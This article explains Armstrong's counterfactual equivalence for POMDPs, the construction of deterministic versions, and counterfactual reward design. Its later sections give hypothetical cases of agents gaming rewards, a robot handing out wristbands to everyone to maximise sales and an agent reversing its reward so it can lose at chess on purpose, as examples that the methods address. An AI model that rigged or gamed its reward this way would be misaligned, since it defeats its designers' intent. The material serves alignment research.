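# Armstrong's counterfactual equivalence of POMDPs and deterministic environments

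## Hidden-state environments and two senses in which they can be the same

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent acting in a world it cannot fully see. At each turn the agent takes an action, the world's hidden state changes, partly by chance, and the agent receives an observation that gives partial information about the new state. Machine learning researchers mostly use POMDPs to look for behaviour that earns a high reward. In *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) took up the more basic question of when two POMDPs describe the same world. He gave two definitions, one stronger than the other, and proved that over any fixed number of turns every POMDP is equivalent in the stronger sense to one whose only randomness is in its starting state.

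The paper grew out of notes that Armstrong posted online in 2017. One of them, *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning*, set out the formalism while Armstrong was working with Jan Leike and Laurent Orseau on how AI systems might learn human values. Another, *Counterfactuals on POMDP*, dated 2 June 2017, contains a first attempt at the stronger definition.

This matters for reward design because a designer may want a reward to depend on what would have happened had the agent behaved differently. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert and later sells drinks. In one of their schemes, its reward for a sale depends on whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. Calculating that reward means working out the result of actions the robot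 didn't take, and a table of probabilities may not be enough to do it. Suppose each of two buttons lights a red or a green lamp with equal chance, and an agent presses the left button and gets red. Even if we know that both buttons are fair, we can't tell whether the right button would have given green, because one mechanism might drive both lamps, or each button might have its own.

### States, histories and beliefs about the start

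Armstrong defines an environment μ as finite sets of states, actions and observations, together with three probability distributions. T₀ is the distribution over starting states, T gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and O gives the probability of each observation given the state. Armstrong leaves out the reward function because he cares about causal structure and can treat any reward as part of what the agent observes.

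In the concert robot example, one customer arrives. The starting state is whether that customer is old enough to drink, and T₀ assigns each possibility probability 1/2. The robot sees only whether the customer looks old enough, and under O this appearance is correct with probability 2/3. The robot can give a wristband, refuse one or check the customer's card. Under T, a wristband given to an adult stays on, while one given to a minor stays on with probability 99/100, because human staff check one customer in a hundred and correct any mistake.

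A history is the alternating record of observations and actions available to the agent, o₀a₁o₁a₂o₂…. For example, "looks adult, give wristband, wristband stays on" is a history of one turn, and it doesn't include the customer's age. A policy π gives the probability of each possible next action after each history. Together, μ and π determine the probability of every history. To calculate it, we multiply the probabilities of the starting state, observations, state changes and actions for each sequence of hidden states that could have produced the history, then add the results.

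From a history the agent can reason back to the start by Bayes' rule:

μ(s₀ = s | h) = μ(h | s₀ = s, π) μ(s₀ = s) / Σₛ′ μ(h | s₀ = s′, π) μ(s₀ = s′)

The policy π appears on the right but doesn't affect the result. It depends only on the history, so it contributes the same factor to the numerator and to every term of the denominator, and cancels. Suppose the robot gives wristbands to adult-looking customers with probability p. When the wristband stays on, the weight for "adult" is 1/2 × 2/3 × p × 1, and the weight for "minor" is 1/2 × 1/3 × p × 99/100. The belief that the customer is an adult is then about 0.669 for any p above zero. It was 0.667 on looks alone, so the robot has learned very little from the rare human check. If the robot had checked the card and a wristband had followed, the belief would have risen to 1. The agent's actions therefore affect how much it learns about the starting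 state, but not the state itself. Two agents with the same history hold the same belief about that state, however they chose their actions.

### One agent with one history

Armstrong calls two environments similar if they have the same actions and observations, even if their hidden states differ. Similar environments have the same possible histories, and any policy for one can be used in the other.

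Similar environments μ and μ\* are m-equivalent if, for every policy π and every pair of histories h and h′ of at most m turns,

μ(h′ | h, π) = μ\*(h′ | h, π).

Whatever the agent has seen so far, it should expect the same continuations in both environments. The environments are equivalent, rather than just m-equivalent, if this holds for every m. An agent that lives through one history then cannot tell which environment it is in. No number of separate runs would help either, because they show only how often each history occurs under each policy, and those frequencies are the same in both environments.

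In the example of the two lamp buttons, this leaves out what the other button would have done on the same occasion. You can't learn that from separate presses, however many you make.

### Several agents with the same luck

To define "the same occasion", Armstrong imagines several agents sharing one environment, though he admits that sharing is tricky to define. He proposes that two agents in the same state who choose the same action move to the same next state and make the same next observation. An agent who chooses a different action goes elsewhere, but is subject to the same luck.

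He makes this exact with what he calls an environment policy: a complete list of how every chance event would turn out. The list has three parts. T̂₀ is a single starting state. T̂(s, a, i) is the state that follows when an agent in state s takes action a on turn i. Ô(s, i) is the observation that an agent makes on arriving in state s on turn i. With such a list in hand nothing remains to chance, apart from any randomness in the agents' own choices. The environment μ gives each list of length m a probability:

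μ(T̂₀, T̂, Ô) = T₀(T̂₀) × ∏ T(T̂(s, a, i) | s, a) × ∏ O(Ô(s, i) | s)

The first product runs over every state, every action and every turn from 1 to m, and the second over every state and every turn from 0 to m. Each entry of the list is drawn independently, including entries for situations that no agent ever reaches.

For a single agent, it makes no difference whether all the random outcomes in the list are drawn beforehand or each is drawn when it is needed, because the turn number goes up at each step and so one history never uses the same entry twice. With two agents it does matter, because both may reach the same entry.

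Write e for an environment policy. Similar environments μ and μ\* are m-counterfactually equivalent if, for any number n of agents with policies π₁ to πₙ and any histories h₁ to hₙ of at most m turns, the sum

Σₑ μ(e) × μ(h₁ | e, π₁) × … × μ(hₙ | e, πₙ)

has the same value when μ\* and its own environment policies take the place of μ. The sum is the joint probability that the first agent sees h₁, the second sees h₂ and so on, all with the same luck. If the agents' policies involve no randomness, each factor after μ(e) is 0 or 1, and the sum is simply the total probability of the lists under which every agent ends up with its stated history. Again the m drops out if the condition holds for every m.

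Counterfactual equivalence implies ordinary equivalence. When n = 1, the sum is μ(h | π), so the two environments agree on the probability of every history under every policy. They therefore also agree on μ(h′ | h, π), which equals μ(h′ | π) / μ(h | π) if h′ continues h and zero otherwise.

### Two actions and four outcomes

Armstrong uses three small environments to show that the converse fails. In each, the agent sees the same first observation, chooses action 0 or 1, sees outcome 0 or 1, and stops.

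The environment μ has one starting state, and a separate fair coin flip decides which of its two outcomes each action leads to. For μ′, Armstrong splits the starting state into two equally likely hidden states, which the agent cannot tell apart. The hidden state determines the outcome of action 0, while a fair coin flip still decides the outcome of action 1. μ″ also has two equally likely hidden starting states, but the starting state determines the outcome of both actions. Either action gives outcome 0 from the first state and outcome 1 from the second.

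An agent who takes either action in any of the three sees each outcome with probability 1/2. That is the whole of its experience, so all three environments are equivalent. Now put two agents in the same environment with the same luck, and let one take action 0 and the other action 1. Their joint results have these probabilities:

| Result of action 0 | Result of action 1 | μ | μ′ | μ″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
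| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Armstrong uses the second row. In μ, the list of chance outcomes that sends action 0 to outcome 0 and action 1 to outcome 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/2. In μ′, it has the same probability, because the required hidden start has probability 1/2 and the separate chance for action 1 contributes the other factor of 1/2. In μ″, no hidden start produces that pair. So μ and μ′ are counterfactually equivalent, while μ″ is equivalent to both but not counterfactually equivalent to either.

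One of the 2017 notes, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, illustrates these diagrams with an agent that is unsure which of two rewards to pursue. It can wait for a human to confirm one or pick one at random, and either way each reward is equally likely to come up. If the agent picks at random, it learns nothing about what the human would have said if μ is the right model, but can infer the human's answer exactly if μ″ is. A log of past runs, each containing one choice, would look the same under both models.

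Besides 1/4 and 0, the second row could hold any other number from 0 to 1/2 and still be compatible with fair chances for each action on its own. The forum post *Counterfactuals Thick and Thin* treats this freedom as normal. When chance is a uniform random variable, a "thin" counterfactual is any choice of how to pair that variable's values with outcomes for each action, and there are often several such choices. The pairing in μ″ gives both actions the same number. The crossed pairing, where the hidden start that gives 0 for one action gives 1 for the other, would put 1/2 in the second row.

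Later work on fully observed decision processes has measured how much counterfactual probabilities can vary among causal models that fit the same transition table. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives a toy process with three states, observed moving from state 0 to state 1. The counterfactual question is where it would have gone had it started in state 1. The table gives probabilities of 0.4 for state 0 and 0.6 for state 2, but across all the causal models that fit the table, each of these counterfactual probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1. The popular Gumbel-max model yields 0.35 and 0.65. Bounds as wide as 0 to 1 are of little use, so the paper adds two assumptions. The first, counterfactual stability, allows the outcome to differ from the observed one only if the change of state or action has made the new outcome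 more likely relative to the observed one. The second, counterfactual monotonicity, requires that observing an outcome never makes it less likely in the counterfactual, and that a possible outcome which did not occur never becomes more likely. With both assumptions, the bounds in this example narrow to exactly 0.4 and 0.6.

Armstrong's product formula also gives 0.4 and 0.6 here, for a simpler reason. It draws the outcomes for different states independently, so what happened from state 0 is no evidence about state 1. This independence is a convention that doesn't follow from the table of probabilities. A modeller who believes that two outcomes depend on each other has to encode that dependence in a hidden state, as Armstrong does in μ″.

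Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) make the same point in reinforcement learning in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*. They rewrite a POMDP as fixed functions with random "scenarios" as inputs. Their example is Alice, who took one of two job offers and wonders how the other would have gone. She can compare the two jobs by holding the scenario fixed if the model contains the facts about both companies as a scenario, but not if it contains only the probability of each outcome given each job.

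### The definition of June 2017

Armstrong's first definition worked differently. Suppose an agent has lived through a history hₙ, and the question is how likely a different history hₘ would have been, where the two share a beginning hₜ and then part. *Counterfactuals on POMDP* defines the answer as

Σₛ μ(sₜ = s | hₙ) × μ(hₘ | hₜ, sₜ = s).

One first infers the hidden state at the branching point, using everything the agent saw afterwards, and then runs the environment forward from that state with new random draws. Two environments are counterfactually equivalent in this older sense if they give the same result for every such history.

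The old definition correctly distinguishes μ from μ″. (These are the paper's labels; the note swaps μ′ and μ″.) Suppose the agent took action 1 and saw outcome 1. In μ, the probability that action 0 would have given outcome 0 is 1/2. In μ″, the observation implies the second hidden starting state, from which action 0 never gives outcome 0, so the probability is 0. The paper's definition gives the same two probabilities.

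A problem arises when the imagined agent repeats the real one's action. Suppose the agent took action 0 and saw outcome 0. If we ask what it would have seen had it taken action 0, we would want the answer to be outcome 0 with certainty. But μ has only one starting state to infer, so the old formula treats the outcome as a new coin toss and gives 1/2. In μ′ the hidden starting state fixes the outcome of action 0, so the formula gives 1. If the definition covers all histories, as worded, then it distinguishes μ from μ′, which the note presents as counterfactually equivalent.

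The example can be defended by reading the note as a claim about what would have happened under *other* actions, so that the imagined agent has to choose differently at the branching point. This defence does not extend much beyond the example. Suppose an agent goes through the left or the right door, both of which lead to the same room, and then tosses a coin there. It went left and tossed heads. If it had gone right and tossed, heads would have had a probability of 1/2 under the old formula. But if we rewrite the environment so that a hidden starting state already fixes how the coin will land, the old formula gives 1. The paper's main theorem rests on moving chance into the starting state in this way. Under the old definition, that would change the counterfactuals, and the theorem would be false.

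Under the new definition it survives, because both agents take the same action in the same state on the same turn, so the toss is a single entry in the shared list. Both agents see heads in the original environment and in the rewritten one. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) uses the same rule within a single time step, where the same state and action under the same random term must lead to the same outcome.

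Buesing and colleagues prove that one can infer some of the randomness from a record, draw the rest afresh, and still get correct forecasts on average, provided the records come from the model itself. The older method therefore still works for estimating how well a new policy would do over many runs. A question about one particular run, where the coin has already come up heads, needs the stricter rule.

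Under the stricter rule, the result depends heavily on how the modeller divides up the states. If the room counts as one state, an agent that went left and tossed heads would certainly have tossed heads after going right. If the modeller splits it into "the room, entered from the left" and "the room, entered from the right", with the same observations in both, the coin has two entries in the list and the probability that the agent would have tossed heads after going right falls back to 1/2. The two models are equivalent, and no single agent could tell them apart.

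## Moving all the chance into the starting state

Armstrong proves that for any environment μ and any number of turns m, there is an environment μ\* that is m-counterfactually equivalent to μ and in which only the choice of starting state is random. In μ\*, taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, and each state always produces the same observation.

For the concert robot, the starting state would include whether the customer is an adult or a minor, whether their looks are misleading, and whether the human staff will check their wristband. The state in which a minor looks adult and escapes the check has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 99/100 = 0.165. From there, each of the robot's actions has only one possible result.

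### The construction and its proof

Each state of μ\* is a triple (s, e, i), where s is a state of μ, e is an environment policy (a complete list of chance outcomes) and i is the turn number. Three rules define the environment:

- The starting state (T̂₀, e, 0) has probability μ(e), where T̂₀ is the starting state given in the list e. All other states have starting probability zero.
- In state (s, e, i), the agent observes Ô(s, i).
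- Action a leads from (s, e, i) to (T̂(s, a, i+1), e, i+1).

μ\* draws the whole list once at the start, and every later step looks up an entry in it. The paper's last rule uses T̂(s, a, i), but its lists number the transitions from 1 to m, so the move out of turn 0 needs entry 1. After turn m the list runs out, and any rule works because the theorem covers only m turns.

To show that the joint probabilities match, Armstrong compares the sums in the definition of counterfactual equivalence term by term. The transitions and observations of μ\* are deterministic, so any of its environment policies that departs from them has probability zero. The remaining environment policies differ only in their starting state. Each of these starting states contains one environment policy e from μ and has probability μ(e), so each remaining environment policy of μ\* corresponds to exactly one of μ with the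 same probability.

Suppose one agent is in μ with the list e, another is in μ\* with the matching starting state, and they take the same actions. Both environments use the same entry of e on every turn, so the agents make the same observations. A policy depends only on the history, so two agents with the same policy and the same history choose their next actions with the same probabilities. Each history therefore has the same probability given e in both environments. This holds for each of n agents separately, so the products in the two sums are equal, and so are the sums.

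### Eight states or 488 million

In the example of two actions and four outcomes, μ has five states: the start and the four endings. Four environment policies have non-zero probability, 1/4 each. We can call them 00, 01, 10 and 11, where the first digit is the result of action 0 and the second is the result of action 1. A deterministic version needs eight states: a starting state for each policy, all with the same first observation, and the four endings. From 01, for instance, action 0 always gives outcome 0 and action 1 always gives outcome 1. If two agents face the same environment policy and take different actions, they get each pair of results with probability 1/4 in both μ and the deterministic version.

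The general recipe produces far more states because it includes lists that have no chance of occurring. With five states, two actions and one turn, T̂ has ten entries with five possible values each, and T̂₀ also has five possible values, which makes 5 × 5¹⁰ lists. Combining these with five states and two turn numbers gives 2 × 5¹² = 488,281,250 states. Armstrong's figure leaves out the observation entries, which make no difference here because each state has only one possible observation. Including them, as the definition strictly requires, would multiply the total by 5¹⁰. Keeping only the states that an agent could reach leaves twelve, made up of four starts and eight endings, where each ending still includes its list. Merging the endings that look alike gives the eight-state version.

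### Why the number of turns must be finite

Each extra turn adds entries to the lists. In the same example with two turns, the recipe gives 3 × 5²² states, about seven quadrillion, even without counting the observation entries.

A construction that uses fewer starting states can slow this growth but can't always stop it. Suppose an agent sees the result of one fair coin toss per turn. There are 2ᵐ equally likely sequences of m tosses, and in a deterministic environment each starting state produces only one of them for given actions. The environment therefore needs at least 2ᵐ starting states, so no finite set is enough for every m.

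Armstrong writes that the limit of the construction has a countably infinite number of states, but a deterministic version of the endless coin that works for unlimited play needs uncountably many starting states. If there were only countably many, at least one would have positive probability, and the sequence of tosses it produces would have at least that probability at every length. But the probability of any particular sequence of fair tosses shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. Needing uncountably many states puts the deterministic version outside Armstrong's definition of an environment.

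### What an agent can learn

In a deterministic version, an agent that knows the rules can learn only about the starting state. Armstrong uses this to define a pure learning process: an estimate P that gives each history h of at most m turns a number between 0 and 1, and that one can write, for some deterministic version μ\*, as

P(h) = Σₛ pₛ × μ\*(s₀ = s | h),

where each pₛ is a constant between 0 and 1. The constants never change, so P moves only when the agent's beliefs about the starting state do.

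In the eight-state version, if p = 1 for the starting states 10 and 11 and p = 0 for 00 and 01, then P is the probability that action 0 gives outcome 1. P starts at 1/2. Taking action 0 moves it to 0 or 1, while taking action 1 leaves it at 1/2, because in this environment the result of action 1 is no evidence about what action 0 would do.

An estimate that is 1 after outcome 1 and 0 after outcome 0, whichever action the agent took, isn't a pure learning process in μ. For the starting state 10, p would have to be 1 to give the right value after action 0, but 0 to give the right value after action 1. The same estimate is pure in μ″ because both actions reveal the same hidden fact. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses a formula of the same form to define "uninfluenceable" reward learning, with whole environments in place of starting states.

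μ has many deterministic versions, but the choice among them does not affect what counts as pure learning. Theorem 9 of Armstrong's paper shows that if P is a pure learning process, one can write it in the form above using *any* deterministic version, with suitable constants.

In a deterministic environment, a starting state and a policy without randomness together fix the whole history. Each starting state therefore corresponds to a table with one history for every such policy, and Armstrong's proof groups the starting states that have identical tables. A group's probability is the probability that every policy would produce the history listed for it in the group's table, if all the policies were run from the same randomly drawn starting state. Counterfactual equivalence makes this joint probability the same in every deterministic version, so each group has the same total probability in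 all of them, even if it contains a different number of states. Ordinary equivalence would not be enough, because it compares only one policy at a time.

Armstrong chooses the constants by taking a weighted average of p over each group of starting states. Suppose one version has two equally likely starting states in a group, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.8, and another version has a single state in their place. Setting p = 0.5 for the single state leaves P unchanged after every history, because a history is compatible with either the whole group or none of it.

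### Earlier constructions and a contrasting result

Ng and Jordan (2000), in *PEGASUS*, had already moved the randomness of transitions into the starting state, in order to search for good policies. They assume the simulator is a function g(s, a, p) that returns the next state, given a random number p between 0 and 1 supplied from outside. They then put an infinite sequence of these numbers into the starting state, (s, p₁, p₂, …). Action a uses up the first number and leads to (g(s, a, p₁), p₂, p₃, …). Because the state contains infinitely many real numbers, the transformation works for unlimited play. Every policy has the same expected reward as before. A programmer can therefore draw one batch of starting states and score every candidate policy on it, which turns a noisy comparison into an ordinary optimisation problem. In one experiment, Ng and Jordan used the method to find a policy for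 riding a bicycle.

For this purpose, Ng and Jordan need to preserve only the value of each policy. Suppose that in the two-action example, g gives outcome 0 for either action when p₁ is at most 1/2. The outcomes of both actions then depend on the same random number, and the transformed environment behaves like μ″ even if the original was μ. Ng and Jordan note that many functions g fit the same transition probabilities and leave the user to pick the most natural one. Armstrong adds a condition for preserving the joint results of different actions and shows that there is always a deterministic version that meets it. By Theorem 9, all versions that meet this condition are interchangeable for learning.

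Buesing and colleagues use structural causal models, which are fixed functions with random inputs and allow the same freedom as g. The random inputs, or noise, are independent on different turns, but whether two actions on the same turn would have turned out alike depends on the function. Armstrong's environment policies correspond to noise with a separate, independent part for each state and action.

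This question mostly doesn't arise in their main experiment, because its moves are deterministic. The experiment uses the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, altered so that the agent sees each tile as empty with probability 0.9 on each step. Apart from this visual noise, all the chance is in the starting layout. A model that generated layouts from scratch often produced unsolvable ones and misjudged how well policies would do. When the model instead inferred the layout from a full 50-step record, its estimates were accurate.

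Alexander and Pedersen, in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, prove a result that seems at first to conflict with Armstrong's. They show that no translation, in either direction, between a framework where agents and environments are all deterministic and one where both can be random preserves which of two agents earns more. The proof relies on integer rewards. Mixing two random environments in different proportions can produce an endless series of expected rewards that keeps rising but stays below a fixed ceiling. A deterministic agent in a deterministic environment always earns a whole number, so its rewards can't form such a series.

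The two results are consistent because Alexander and Pedersen's deterministic environments have no randomness, even in the starting state. A fair coin that pays 0 or 1 has an expected reward of 1/2, which none of those environments can reproduce. Armstrong's version reproduces it with two equally likely starting states, one paying 0 and the other 1. Alexander and Pedersen do not know whether their result would still hold if rewards could be fractions.

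### A bet on a coin

Theorem 7 preserves the counterfactuals of whatever model it starts from. If the model has the wrong counterfactuals, its deterministic version has them too.

Suppose you bet on heads and win. Would you have won if you had bet on tails? In one model, the coin is tossed after the bet. The deterministic version of this model has four starting states, because each state fixes a separate toss result for each bet. The tails bet would therefore have won with probability 1/2. In another model, the coin is already lying heads or tails under a cup when you bet. This model is already deterministic, with two starting states. Since you won, the coin was heads, and the tails bet would have won with probability 0. In both models any bet wins half the time, so you can't tell which is right from a record of one agent's bets.

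Many people would say that the coin would have landed heads whatever you had bet, even if the toss came after the bet. Armstrong's formalism can express this only if the modeller puts the result of the toss into the hidden state before the bet. An agent that could lift the cup before betting could tell the two models apart, but neither model includes that action.

Oberst and Sontag (2019) show in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* that the same problem arises in decision processes generally, even for someone who knows every transition and reward probability. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2 under the action taken, and 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 under the alternative. The second outcome occurs. Suppose a single random number between 0 and 1 selects the outcome, and each outcome covers a stretch of that interval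 as long as its probability. If the stretches lie in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 under both actions, the alternative would have led to the third outcome. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, it would have led to the fourth.

They find the switch to the third outcome unreasonable, because the alternative action makes that outcome less likely and doesn't change the probability of the observed one. To exclude such cases, they introduced counterfactual stability, the assumption that Lally and colleagues later adopted. In the Gumbel-max model, which satisfies this assumption, each outcome's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number, and the outcome with the highest score occurs. The counterfactual is calculated with the alternative action's probabilities and the same random numbers.

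Stability has different implications for the coin bet depending on how we label the outcomes. If they are "win" and "lose", switching the bet changes neither probability, so the outcome must stay the same and the tails bet would also have won. If they are "heads" and "tails", the coin must stay heads, so the tails bet would have lost.

The Gumbel-max assumption can still help find cases to review, although no patient's chart could show whether it is right. Oberst and Sontag simulated treatment for sepsis, and standard estimates favoured a new policy that was in fact worse than the existing one. They used the assumption to pick out the roughly one patient in ten who had died but supposedly would have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar, which the learned model left out, was dangerously low. A doctor could spot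 that mistake in the patient's chart.

### Bounds on the counterfactual

In 2025, Lally and colleagues calculated bounds without choosing a single causal model. They represent the chance in each turn as a table that lists the next state for every state and action, much like one turn of Armstrong's environment policy. Armstrong draws the table's entries independently, but Lally and colleagues allow any joint distribution over these tables that reproduces the known transition probabilities.

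Let q be the probability of the transition that occurred, and let p be the ordinary probability, under the other action, of the outcome we are asking about. If the two actions have no possible next states in common, the counterfactual probability lies between max(0, (p + q − 1)/q) and min(1, p/q). For the coin bet, with the agent's bet included in the state, p and q are both 1/2 and the bounds are 0 and 1. If the coin instead lands heads nine times in ten and the agent wins a bet on heads, q is 0.9 and p is 0.1, so the probability that a bet on tails would have won is at most 1/9, or about 0.11.

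Experiments by Lally and colleagues show the same pattern. In a fairly predictable grid-navigation task, the average gap between the bounds was 0.08 with both of their extra assumptions and 0.10 with neither. In a much more random version, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.65. They also used the bounds to choose policies by their worst case. These policies had better worst cases than Gumbel-max policies in all five test environments, as expected, since only their method optimises for the worst case.

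In 2026 Lally and colleagues extended the bounds to transition probabilities estimated from limited data. Under the best estimate, changing a patient's dose might seem enough to have prevented a bad outcome, but not under other estimates that fit the records. Their method looks for the smallest set of changed actions that would have prevented the outcome under all these estimates and every causal model that satisfies the two assumptions. More data can narrow the uncertainty about the probabilities, but uncertainty about the causal model remains. In *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, Rossetto and Antonucci (2026) calculate tight bounds without a full causal graph, using only the ordering of variables that the counterfactual question implies.

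De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, separates the testable part of a causal model from the part that someone has to choose. Two of De Lara's models fit the same imaginary drug trial, in which average health is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6. Alice took dose 4 and scored 5. One model assumes that patients keep their rank when the dose changes and predicts that Alice would have scored about 6.9 at dose 6, while the other assumes that the ranks reverse and predicts about 12.6. No trial could decide between the two models, since nobody can give Alice both doses under the same conditions.

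The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that such claims are "metaphysical" and that causal analysis should do without them. De Lara accepts that the choice is "arbitrary and unfalsifiable" but replies that concepts such as harm and fairness to an individual depend on it, so analysts should make the choice openly.

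## Rewards that depend on what would have happened

The concert robot in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper is rewarded for how it does two jobs. At the door, it loses 1 whenever it asks for a customer's identity card, and 1 if human staff catch it assigning a wristband wrongly. At the bar, it gains 1 for serving a drink to a customer with a wristband and loses 1 for serving a customer without one.

If only the door penalties counted, the robot would give wristbands to customers who look adult and refuse everyone else. It would be wrong about one customer in three, and staff check one in a hundred, so the expected penalty is 1/300. Half the customers would have wristbands at the bar, and each of them earns the robot a reward of 1, so the expected total is 149/300 per customer. The robot can earn more by giving wristbands to everyone. Staff then catch a minor with probability 1/200, in which case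 the robot receives a penalty of 1 and loses the sale. In all other cases it gains 1 at the bar. The expected reward is 199/200 − 1/200, or 99/100. A robot that maximises this reward therefore defeats the purpose of the wristbands, which is to show who is old enough to drink.

### Imagining a default policy

Armstrong and O'Rourke replace the event X, "the customer has a wristband", with an event Y, "the customer would have a wristband if the robot always checked cards". They call this method a policy counterfactual, and the imagined behaviour is the default policy, π₀.

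Let I_X(h) be the probability that X happened in a complete history h. For each starting state s, the robot calculates how likely X would be under the default policy:

I_X(π₀, s, μ) = Σₕ μ(h | s₀ = s, π₀) × I_X(h)

It then averages these numbers, using its current beliefs about the starting state:

I_Y(h) = Σₛ μ(s₀ = s | h) × I_X(π₀, s, μ)

A customer whose card the robot checks gets a wristband if and only if they are an adult, so here I_Y(h) is the probability that the customer is an adult. Serving a drink now earns a reward of 2I_Y(h) − 1, which is positive when the customer is more likely than not to be an adult.

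The event Y is unriggable, which means that after any history, the expected final value of I_Y is the same whatever policy the robot follows. The numbers I_X(π₀, s, μ) are constants, because the designer fixes the default policy in advance. The robot's beliefs change, but a Bayesian can't expect them to change in a particular direction. Suppose a customer looks adult, so I_Y is 2/3. The expected final value of I_Y is then 2/3 whether the robot checks the card or gives a wristband. If it checks the card, I_Y goes to 1 with probability 2/3 and to 0 with probability 1/3. If it gives a wristband, staff remove the wristband with probability 1/300, which sends I_Y to 0, and otherwise I_Y rises to 200/299.

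With the new reward, giving this customer a wristband is worth 100/300, refusing is worth 98/300 and checking the card is worth −100/300, assuming the robot then makes the best choice at the bar. For a customer who looks underage, refusing is worth 0 and giving a wristband is worth −2/300. So the robot goes back to sorting customers honestly.

The default policy doesn't need to be good. Always checking cards would earn −1 per customer under the original reward, but the robot only has to work out what would happen if it did so. A drawback is that staff can no longer use wristbands to overrule the robot, because it serves anyone it believes to be an adult, with or without a wristband.

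### Why the luck has to be in the starting state

The formula works for the robot because the customer's age is part of the starting state and settles what a card check would show. It can fail if chance settles the matter later. Take the agent from the two-action example, which can wait for a human to choose reward 0 or reward 1 (action 0) or pick one at random (action 1). The default policy is to wait, and Y is "the human would choose reward 1". The value of I_Y depends on the model:

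| What the agent has seen | μ | μ′, or any deterministic version of μ | μ″ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waited, human chose reward 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Waited, human chose reward 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Picked at random, got reward 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Picked at random, got reward 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

In μ, I_Y stays at 1/2 even after the human answers, because the formula samples the randomness again from the starting state, as the June 2017 definition did. An agent with this reward would pursue an equal mixture of the two rewards whatever the human told it.

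μ and μ′ are counterfactually equivalent, but in μ′, I_Y changes to 1 or 0 when the agent hears the human's choice. This formula can therefore give different rewards for counterfactually equivalent models.

With μ″, a random pick is as informative as the human's answer, so the agent will pick at random if waiting takes time. The event is still unriggable, as it is in μ and μ′, because the proof holds for any model. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their definition depends on μ, but add that another model that is equivalent for the agent would also work. That model would give an unriggable event, though perhaps not the one the designer had in mind.

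A designer can avoid the trouble with μ by applying the formula to a deterministic version of μ, which exists for any fixed number of turns by Armstrong's main theorem. Every deterministic version gives the same I_Y. The starting states that Armstrong's proof of Theorem 9 groups together all lead to the same history under the default policy, so they have the same value of I_X(π₀, s, μ\*), and each group's total probability is the same in every deterministic version. I_Y is the probability that a second agent, following the default policy with the same luck, would see X, given what the first agent has seen.

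The environment often doesn't need to be fully deterministic. In μ′ the result of picking at random still depends on chance, but this has no effect on an agent that waits, and the values of I_Y are correct. The designer only has to move the chance events that determine X under the default policy into the starting state. But the designer must still decide whether μ or μ″ has the right counterfactuals and, as with the coin bet, can't tell from records of single runs.

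### Asking a parent

Even the reward from μ″ is unriggable, so ruling out random picks requires a stronger condition. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* defines one using counterfactual equivalence. A process that gives each candidate reward a probability after each history is uninfluenceable on μ if it takes the form of a pure learning process in some environment counterfactually equivalent to μ, meaning that its probabilities there change only as the agent learns about the starting state. Learning from the human's choice meets this condition because μ′ is such an environment. A process that also learns from a random pick would meet it on μ″ but does not on μ.

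In 2020, Armstrong and colleagues restated the definition using environments instead of starting states, so the counterfactuals depend on which environments the designer includes and the prior probability of each.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whichever reward that parent names, where banking is worth 10 and medicine 1. If the parents are certain to agree, and each answer is equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable because asking either parent reveals the same fact about the world. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable because the child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask.

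Now suppose the parents answer independently, with each answer equally likely. The process is unriggable, because the chance of hearing "banker" is 1/2 from either parent, but it's influenceable. Consider the world in which the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother has said "banker", the child is certain that banking is right and this world is still possible, so banking must be the correct reward in it. By the same reasoning, if the father has said "doctor", medicine must be the correct reward in that same world. No fixed assignment of rewards to worlds can satisfy both. If the two actions are asking the mother and asking the father, independent parents correspond to μ and parents who always agree to μ″.

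The process in this case is unriggable only if the two possible disagreements are equally likely. If the child reads in the mother's diary that she favours banking, asking her guarantees that answer while asking the father doesn't, and the process becomes riggable. If the parents always agree, the process stays unriggable, since evidence about one is also evidence about the other.

Unriggable learning can also have bad results without any new information. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and gets a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it gets the reward for losing instead. Whether or not it does this, "white wins" is the rewarded outcome with probability 1/2, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

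A riggable learning process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is worse under every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under either reward function. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 and asking the father yields only 1, even though asking the father would have been better under either function. The paper proves that an unriggable process never leads to such a choice, while any riggable process can if the designer substitutes suitable reward functions.

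### Rewriting unriggable learning

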